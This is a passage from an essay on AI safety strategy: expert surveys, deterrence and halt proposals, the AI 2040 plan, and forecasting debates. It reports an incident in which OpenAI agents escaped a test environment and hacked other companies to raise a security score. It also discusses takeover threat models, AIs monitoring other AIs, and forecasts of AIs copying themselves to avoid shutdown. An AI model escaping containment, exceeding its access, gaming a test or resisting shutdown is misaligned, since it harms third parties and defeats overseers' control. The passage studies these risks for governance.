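Zollman then simulated larger groups 10,000 times each. In a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, the group found the better option more often than when everyone saw all the results, but it took longer. When he tested every possible network of six people, the networks with fewer connections were generally more reliable. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) repeated the exercise with records of contacts between real people. Groups agreed on the wrong answer only in the fully connected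 network used for comparison, and only on the harder problems.

The advantage of sparse communication depends on the settings. Zollman had made the options almost identical, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) covered a much wider range. With six researchers and a better option that succeeded 51% of the time, the ring's advantage was only about two percentage points, and at 53% it almost disappeared. Even on Zollman's original problem, larger groups gained little from sparse communication. A hundred fully connected researchers found the better option in 99.12% of runs, compared with 100% for the ring, but they needed only 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977 for the ring.

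Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that reducing communication is poor advice, because a group can get the same benefit with fewer drawbacks by adding people or collecting more data. Across the models, some members consistently needed to keep a different opinion for a while. Zollman doesn't claim that isolation is generally good either. He found in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (2012) that more contact sometimes helps people reach both agreement and the truth, and he wrote in his 2025 review that there is no simple rule.

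Strategy in 2012 looked like one of the hard cases, with few researchers and very little data. But in Zollman's simulations, each round of tests brings new results, which may show that a minority was right. Strategists rarely got such results, so keeping them apart would have preserved their disagreements without providing any way to resolve them.

The models are more useful as a warning about what happens when a group drops an option. Once the proposal to put intelligence amplification first had faded, MIRI's mathematics workshops could not show whether that approach would have worked. Early agreement is therefore worrying if it stops people from studying the alternatives, but more reassuring if people reached it separately and some are still looking for reasons to change their minds.

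Chris Leong, who had just co-led a fellowship on AI safety in Sydney, argues in *Path to Victory* (2026) that getting people to agree on exactly what the problem is would probably do more harm than good, because they could more easily neglect some value or threat completely. For example, if five groups each have a 30% chance of overlooking a threat, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is about 0.2%. If they all adopt the same definition of the problem, that chance may be 30%.

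Leong concedes in a footnote that there are big disadvantages too. He also printed several criticisms of *Path to Victory* that he had asked ChatGPT to write. One of them, a good reply to his argument, is that people with different definitions may work against each other, for example when some want AI research to be more open and others want it to be more secret. Leong's argument is convincing for research, since one group can study accidents while another studies misuse. It is less convincing for decisions that bind everybody, because nobody can both publish a result and keep it secret.

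### Prediction and effects on the world

Predictions have the advantage that they can eventually be checked against events. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better. The Uncertain Future was intended to improve people's forecasts, and in 2021 Muehlhauser named both poor forecasting ability and the lack of clarity as obstacles to choosing goals.

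A good forecasting score can still mislead, because the questions that resolve soon may not be the ones that matter. Somebody also has to choose the questions, and one of Flynn's readers pointed out that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock treats asking good questions and answering them as separate skills. Nobody can score a forecast about an option that strategists rejected, because nobody sees how it would have turned out. A useful warning can also look like a mistake. If someone predicts a disaster unless a law passes, and the law passes, the lack of a disaster doesn't show whether the warning was right.

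Funders tend to care more about effects on laws, companies and research. Open Philanthropy uses the Nunn-Lugar Act as a model of what technology governance can achieve. As the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, two foundations funded a task force on the danger that its nuclear weapons would end up in the wrong hands. Ash Carter, who later became US defence secretary, presented a report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. They introduced the Act that year to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,616 warheads.

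Here one can trace the effect from a grant to a report, a law and a number of warheads. But it is hard to say how much the report changed, because by Carter's own account the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he met them. With AI there is nothing like a warhead to count, and a large effect may be harmful. Muehlhauser listed work that he suspected had improved the chances of a good outcome, but added that each piece had presumably done so only very slightly, and usually with some doubt about whether it had helped or harmed.

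### Limited damage

The last criterion is how much harm a strategy does if its main assumption is false. Open Philanthropy had a practical reason to care about this, because it makes many risky grants in the hope that a few will succeed spectacularly. Such a funder can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing but far fewer that do damage. A similar concern made Flynn reluctant to recommend laws that would be hard to reverse. People still argue over whether MIRI's plan failed without doing much harm.

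To apply the criterion, strategists can assume they are wrong, then work out what they would lose and how soon they would notice. They can also add safeguards. In 2021 Muehlhauser advised people interested in strategy to study "defence in depth", the use of several layers of protection in case one fails, as practised in fields such as nuclear power and aviation.

Adding safeguards helps less if the same thing can defeat all of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes this point about techniques for keeping AI systems safe. Suppose three techniques each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail at once 0.1% of the time. But if half of each technique's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three, they all fail at once at least 5% of the time. A community that funds three plans has the same problem if all three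 assume that AI companies will cooperate.

This criterion favours cautious plans, and caution can be a mistake. A small research programme that harms nobody directly can still leave everyone worse off if it takes the place of something that would have worked.

### An invented institute

Imagine an institute with 20 strategists. One respected member persuades the other 19 that companies should need a government licence to train the most powerful AI models. Their paper answers every objection anyone has raised and concludes that licences are slightly better than doing nothing. They give an 80% chance that parliament will pass a licensing law within three years, and it does.

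They estimate a 50% chance that the licensing law will do 100 units of good, a 40% chance that it will do 100 units of harm by driving companies to a country with weaker rules, and a 10% chance that it will make no difference. Its expected benefit is therefore 10 units.

| Criterion | The institute's record | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished argument | Answers every known objection | Yes |
| Better map | Does not compare licences with other policies | No |
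| Consensus | All 20 agree | Yes |
| Strategic clarity | 40% chance that the policy does harm | No |
| Accurate prediction | Gave the law an 80% chance, and it passed | Yes |
| Effects | The law is in force | Yes |
| Limited damage | Companies that leave are unlikely to return | No |

Agreement and influence don't show that this group's strategy is good, even though the group would look exceptionally successful by those measures alone. The unanimous vote is weak evidence because 19 of the 20 voters heard the same argument from the same person. The forecast doesn't show that the policy is good either, because it was about whether the law would pass.

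The strategists could improve the plan without settling whether licences work. Suppose they persuade parliament to let the law expire after two years unless renewed, and this cuts the possible harm from 100 units to 30 while leaving the possible benefit unchanged. The expected benefit rises to $0.5 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 30 = 38$, although the chance that the policy does harm is still 40%.

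## Has anyone produced a full strategy since, and do people agree more?

By 2021, money was no longer the main obstacle to strategy work on AI. Muehlhauser had been short of money at SI, but at Open Philanthropy he couldn't find enough good projects to fund. Very few people shared the foundation's concern for the distant future, and those who did couldn't agree on what it should pay for.

The experienced people Muehlhauser had consulted agreed on very little, and he thought there might be even less consensus than a few years before. They still disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress was safer, and about how a catastrophe would most likely happen. They also disagreed about whether anyone could align a superhuman AI built with existing methods, that is, make it reliably do what its designers want. He suspected this was partly because the field had grown, so there were more veterans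 with more opinions. Several people, including him, had tried to work out which goals were worth pursuing, but it wasn't clear that they had made much progress.

A reader who had helped governments with long-term planning found this surprising, because hardly anyone seemed to have tried the basic exercises. In forestry or risk management, planners list possible goals, work through scenarios and rehearse decisions around a table. The reader had asked several institutes about gaps in their research, and had repeatedly heard that this work was not happening or was another organisation's job. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of it in private, but it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already like its conclusions.

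Both of them could be right. Papers can't start a public debate if they stay private, and SI's unpublished notes had caused the same frustration in 2012. But if the papers didn't persuade the few experts who read them, publishing them would probably have clarified where people disagreed without changing many minds.

### What surveys and interviews found

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, tried to map the disagreement by classifying and comparing whole outlooks, without surveying anyone. He treats a strategic perspective as a set of views that tend to go together: assumptions about the technology and the politics, a rough story of how things turn out well, historical analogies, and the goals that follow. Maas found plenty of careful work on parts of the problem, but no position that a large share of the field had accepted.

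He also asked whether the field needs consensus at all. It might be enough for each group to have its own clear plan, as long as the groups don't seriously interfere with each other. Maas calls this coherence. It is easier to achieve than agreement, and it rules out the worst case, in which one group tries to publish what another is trying to keep secret.

In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people who seemed knowledgeable about AI governance for its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, and 107 replied. They said how they would feel about funding each of 53 possible goals and described their "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity could plausibly manage advanced AI and get lasting good outcomes.

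The list of goals was probably the most useful product. Two training programmes adopted the report as reading, and one newcomer said it showed how large the field was. The report contributed less to public debate, because readers at first had to request access to the results. Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link, but kept its rules about sharing the contents. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which was unlucky timing for the report. A team member admitted in a comment on the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* that the report had some odd omissions as a result.

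One critic thought polling was the wrong method, and that researchers should start from the outcome they want and work backwards to the goals that would produce it. The criticism is fair if the aim is clarity, because a poll can measure how many people support a goal but not whether achieving it would help.

Experts agree on some things. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do to 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. Schuett and colleagues report overwhelming support for assessing risks before releasing a model, testing it for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit it. But these practices fit almost any strategy. Someone who wants to stop AI development and someone who wants their own country to win the race can both favour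 testing a model before its release.

Open-ended questions brought out more disagreement. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, because many of the field's ideas still existed only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven more or less accepted the story in which a misaligned AI seizes power, and two rejected it. Eight thought technical solutions were important for preventing a disaster. Seven emphasised regulation, and two others were unenthusiastic about it.

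There was no consensus about the community's mistakes either. Nine interviewees thought it had relied too much on abstract arguments such as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, eight found it too insular, and four said that too many people adopted the opinions of a few leaders. These numbers are minimums, because McLean counted only the people who brought up each point. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

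People can want slower AI progress without supporting a pause, so the answers McLean received about the two may not conflict. When McLean asked what the community should do, three people favoured a slowdown and one opposed it. When McLean asked about mistakes, three people named campaigning for a pause, and only one person supported a pause. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, would have preferred slower progress but regarded the proposals for a pause as a panicked response to baseless fears, a distinction that would not have shown up in a survey only about "slowing down".

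MIRI had put mathematics first in 2013, but by 2026 opinion had moved towards politics. That February, the organisers of a private meeting for leaders of work on existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. Advocacy and policy came top when they were asked to pick up to three areas that deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. Their median estimate of the probability that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%, but estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

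One researcher objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and then recommended memos that promoted the most popular cause. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. An organiser answered that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any. Even so, some of this agreement may come from hearing the same few people.

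### Deterring rivals

Some recent authors have gone further and argued for a whole strategy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers one for governments. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

Their main idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which they model on nuclear deterrence. If one country rushes to build superintelligence, it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either way, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, by hacking the training process or, at the extreme, by bombing the data centre. A government that expects sabotage will not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already in this position.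 To keep deterrence stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities, letting rivals see more of what happens inside them, and making clear in advance how a conflict would escalate.

The strategy has two other parts. Governments should keep advanced chips and the most capable models away from terrorists, much as they guard uranium, and they should stay competitive, for example by making their own chips.

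Deterrence works only if a rival notices the project in time, can disable it, and is willing to risk a war. Suppose the chances of these are 70%, 80% and 60%, each given the ones before. The chance that all three hold is then $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.6$, or about 34%, even though each is more likely than not. In practice, noticing may be the hardest, because nobody knows how close a given training run is to producing a dominant AI, whereas a nuclear test is unmistakable.

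It is also doubtful that leaders would be willing to launch a preventive attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that leaders contemplate such attacks, noting that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

By Dai's test, *Superintelligence Strategy* is a partial success. It argues for one specific strategy and explains why its authors find the existing ones inadequate, but it is weaker on considerations about AI itself. Sabotage can delay a dangerous project, but somebody still has to learn how to build a safe one. Hendrycks and colleagues call steering rapidly improving AIs a "wicked problem", meaning an open-ended one that requires constant adaptation. They may well be right, but this leaves a large gap in the argument.

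### Halting development

MIRI now argues for stopping the development of superintelligence altogether. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train AI systems without choosing or understanding the goals that result. In their view, a superintelligence made this way would almost certainly have goals incompatible with human survival, and nobody would get a second try. They call for a treaty banning work towards superintelligence worldwide. Governments would monitor even small collections of advanced chips, stop researchers from publishing more efficient methods and, as a last resort, use force against data centres that break the rules.

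A worldwide halt needs everybody's cooperation, and in 2008 Yudkowsky considered plans like that the hardest kind. A halt makes sense if no small group can succeed, which is roughly what Dai thought in 2011. Yudkowsky now also sees making people more intelligent as the most important work to do during a halt, so MIRI's position is now close to Dai's old proposal.

The main objection is that the treaty might not last. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. Its chance of surviving 10 years is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. For 25 years the chance is 28%, and for a century it is less than 1%. If the treaty collapses before anyone learns how to build a safe AI, the race starts again, possibly with better chips.

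Yudkowsky and Soares argue firmly against building superintelligence. They say much less about how humanity would know when it could safely resume development, so a reader who accepts their whole argument still doesn't have a complete strategy. They could fairly reply that stopping is urgent and should come before planning what to do afterward.

### *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt at a whole strategy and the best candidate for the community's answer to Dai. The project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended with either human extinction or a few people holding power permanently. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors, including the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Staff of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, also worked on *AI 2040* for months.

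The recommendation, called Plan A, is a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. Most of these are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to the rest. The team estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of them.
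2. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect.
3. They agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together, at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres, have other AIs watch them, and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment.
5. Once they are very sure that they have solved it, around 2040, they give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence comes after that.

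This is a slowdown only compared with what the team otherwise expects. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Plan A has a deadline because the agreement behind it could fail, which is also why a halt is risky. Alexander points out that one series of nuclear arms treaties lasted a few decades, while the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme barely lasted two years. Either side might also secretly train a dangerous AI on the untraced 1.5% of chips, though the team expects this would take more than a decade. And as hardware and methods improve, a dangerous AI will eventually need too little computing power for inspectors to detect.

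The plan therefore assumes that computing power stays the bottleneck. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that secret projects would become much more dangerous if a discovery made training 1,000 times more efficient. The hidden 1.5% of chips could then do the work of 15 times the world's entire stock using the old methods. Plan A tries to prevent this by slowing research into better methods and by requiring companies to publish their ideas, which reduces the reward for finding them.

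One reader thought this was backwards and proposed penalties for sharing new ideas, because most progress in AI has come from researchers giving theirs away. A project member answered that such restrictions would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader doubted that officials could slow research at all, and imagined an Indian company publishing a harmless-looking method for making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics gradually notice that the method has also made the AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because of concerns about a data centre's environmental impact, and everyone has copied the method by the time it acts.

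This reader preferred to destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the treaty then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, and could use that time to revive it. This answers the arithmetic about treaties well, because a collapse would no longer restart the race at once. Kokotajlo's team replied that the idea was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but they worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much greater advantage if nobody else had any chips. The reader thought that spies would probably find such a project, and that its chips would wear out after about five years.

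Someone also asked why Plan S, the team's outline of a much longer pause, left out making people more intelligent, arguing that this would be the best use of the extra decades. A team member answered that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already highly intelligent and are racing anyway, and that more intelligent children might race faster. The same dispute took place in 2011, and Byrnes had made much the same objection in 2025. Neither side had much new evidence, except the example of well-known companies with many highly intelligent employees.

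Richard Ngo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, criticised the plan's starting point. He thinks it makes racing look like the default and trust look naive, when the two governments might each act sensibly without an elaborate deal. His critics pointed to the nuclear arms race, in which the superpowers signed their first test-ban treaty only after the Cuban missile crisis.

*AI 2040* tells a year-by-year story in which the American government makes only good decisions while other countries behave realistically. The Lawfare podcast introduced this method as "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a proposal by working out in detail what would happen if a government adopted it. The method exposes missing steps, but SI's own staff warned in 2009 that a detailed story seems more probable than it is. The team reasonably says that Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction, but the plan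 still needs a president wise enough to propose it and most of its steps to work.

*AI 2040* comes closer to passing Dai's test than anything written in 2012. It argues for a particular strategy, describes alternatives, and has over a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification, secret projects and how the treaty might break down. It took most of the team's time for a year, which is within the two years Dai had allowed.

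It doesn't quite pass, for two reasons. First, the team isn't sure that Plan A is better than a pause lasting decades longer. Second, the story relies on AIs that can solve hard philosophical problems, such as what counts as torture in a digital mind. A reader asked how the AIs would acquire this ability, which may not come automatically with intelligence. A team member agreed that this was a big concern and said they should have thought about it more carefully. The omission matters because errors in philosophy were among the first considerations Dai had raised.

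### Agreement to slow down

The question of slowing AI down became more concrete on 21 July, twelve days after a preview in Axios' *First look* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed that day that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a security test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

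A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off slowing down together. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,171 signatures soon after its release and, according to Willison (2026), 1,324 by 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed its aim.

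Some news reports made the agreement sound broader than it was. The headline of Gold's (2026) CNN story, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, suggested that the signers wanted to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more accurately that they wanted tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary.

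The signers agreed on little else, as their comments in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

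Zvi Mowshowitz, a long-standing LessWrong writer who endorsed the statement, explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* how the wording made this possible. The signers asked for preparation rather than action, wrote "pace" where others had written "pause", and did not spell out the risk of extinction. So people could sign without agreeing on when to slow down, by how much, or what they were afraid of. They did agree on having the ability to slow down, which is still an advance on 2021, when veterans couldn't agree on whether slower progress was safer at all.

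Few of the most prominent signers came from the early strategy community. The clearest link is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had discussed MIRI's plans with Muehlhauser and Karnofsky in 2013. Schulman, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, became known for mainstream AI research. The signers' agreement is better evidence than another survey of the community would be, because they did not all learn about the danger from the same few essays. However, they all work in the same industry and had just heard about the same incident.

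### Disagreement about how, and whom to trust

The statement left open what the tools should be. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had recently called for an international standards body to help set protocols for new models. Gold reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea. Such a body could help slow AI development, but companies could also follow common standards while developing AI as fast as before.

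"Pacing" can also mean very different lengths of delay. Suppose a law made each company wait 90 days after building a much stronger model before using it to develop the next one. About 40 such waits would add up to the ten years in Plan A, and MIRI wants a halt with no fixed end. A short delay could still help the other plans, because inspectors who can check whether a company has waited 90 days could also enforce a longer wait.

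People also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher whom McLean interviewed, wanted more open models so that a small elite wouldn't control AI, while another interviewee saw their misuse as a threat to humanity's survival. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a separate letter on open-weight models in 2026 and published its own position instead. In it, Amodei warned that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models.

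People also disagree about whether to trust the companies whose employees signed. Five of McLean's 17 interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, although concern about safety played some part in the founding of all three. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, compared this to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

Three interviewees complained that the community was too close to these companies. Many safety researchers work there, which may bias their judgement, and their contracts limit what they can say about their employers. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, doubted that companies would stay careful voluntarily. She wanted to educate the public instead, so that voters would press governments to act.

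The community is divided about Anthropic. Ngo lists trusting the company too much among the community's current mistakes, and compares this to its earlier trust in OpenAI. A LessWrong writer responding to his argument noted that in 2026 Anthropic had backed out of a commitment not to release dangerous models. The writer accepted that Ngo might be right, but couldn't find a plan that didn't rely on Anthropic in some way. Outside testing and inspection would make trust in Anthropic less important, because rules that inspectors can enforce work even if nobody trusts the company.

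## Can forecasting and structured debate settle the disagreements?

Many of these disagreements are partly about what will happen, so better ways of forecasting and arguing might reduce them. The early strategists mostly just argued, and their best-known debate began in November 2008, when Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky took turns posting on the blog Overcoming Bias about how fast an AI could improve itself.

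### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky thought that once an AI could redesign itself, it might overtake the rest of the world in weeks or even hours, which he and Hanson called going "foom". Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view as one in which various people improve various technologies over decades or centuries, and each new technology gives inventors a starting point for others.

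MIRI later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It keeps its main improvements secret and repeats the process until it can undercut other firms in most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history that had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

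The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

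Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better software helped the engineers but didn't change their brains, whereas a self-improving AI would improve the designer itself. He thought the right precedents were the first animal brains and the first human brains, and that farming set "too low a standard".

Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to identifying exactly where they disagreed. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead, such as how much competitors learn about each other's work and whether quality depends on a few big choices or many small ones. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and suggested more, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson wasn't sure what this meant and did not see why AIs would build up a bigger lead than human teams with tools. They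 largely agreed on which factors mattered but disagreed on how much, which people can sometimes measure.

Nobody could measure it in 2008, because no AI could yet do much to improve itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to use instead. Hanson relied on generalisations that had held up in earlier periods of growth. Yudkowsky thought no earlier period was similar enough, and reasoned from how the mechanism would work. They debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. MIRI's edition of the debate runs to more than 700 pages, but neither man persuaded the other. Better evidence later changed Yudkowsky's mind, though it didn't bring him any closer to Hanson. He conceded that AI in the 2010s had advanced much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended.

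### A tournament of forecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more formal method, a four-month contest described in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages, on their own and in teams. The rules rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

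The plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce estimates that both groups could accept. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that this mostly failed. The gap between the two groups was especially wide for AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives median estimates of 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

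By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
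|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on every row, by a factor of two to four. All four results depended on whether language models would keep improving quickly, so it is fairer to credit the experts with one good guess. Multiplying the four factors would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but that would be justified only if the results were independent.

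Their success does not show that they are right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and clean energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The total was 0.01 million tonnes, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100.

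Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. The tournament is therefore good evidence for combining forecasts, but it gives hardly any reason to trust one group over the other about the end of the century.

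### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments about AI. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

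Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and put questions to AI risk experts. Members of the two groups met in pairs on video calls and summarised each other's positions. By the end, both sides could describe their opponents' arguments well.

The participants came to understand each other, but their estimates changed little. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant gave 25%. Two months later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how politicians and the public had responded to AI that spring, after the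 release of GPT-4.

This is not unusual for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

The participants also looked for cruxes. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which events would settle by 2030. To compare the questions, they calculated how much each participant expected to learn from the answer. Call the catastrophe $U$ and the crux $C$. A participant estimates how likely the crux is, and how likely the catastrophe would be if the crux came true. The probability if it doesn't then follows by arithmetic. The value of information is

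$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U|C),P(U)\big) + P(\text{not }C)\,D\big(P(U|\text{not }C),P(U)\big),$$

where

$$D(p,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The function $D$ measures how much a forecaster gains, on a logarithmic scoring rule, by moving from the old probability $q$ to the new probability $p$, if $p$ is right. A crux is valuable if it is reasonably likely to happen and would change the forecast a lot. An alarming event that almost nobody expects has little value, because the forecaster will probably learn nothing from it.

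In Rosenberg and colleagues' example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if this happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The question therefore has an information value of 0.0045 for her (using base-10 logarithms), about 2% of the 0.217 she would get from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That was typical of the concerned group's better questions. The median participant's own best question had about 5% of the maximum value in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

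A question that teaches two people something may still leave them just as far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also estimated how much each answer would change the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. One of the best questions by this measure was whether the testing group METR, or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. The middle pair on this question, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these answers:

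| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that the tests find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

If the tests find these abilities, the gap between them grows from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, because Yael becomes more worried and Blake hardly reacts. If they don't, it shrinks to about 19. A compromise between their two forecasts puts the chance of a positive result at about 22%. The expected gap is then

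$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6,$$

which is about one point less than before. On their logarithmic scale, Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%.

Even this small reduction depends on whose forecast of the tests we use. With Yael's own figure of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. She can't expect the tests to make her less worried on average, because then she should already be less worried. The expected reduction comes from using the forecast of Blake, who thinks that the tests will probably find nothing and that Yael will then calm down.

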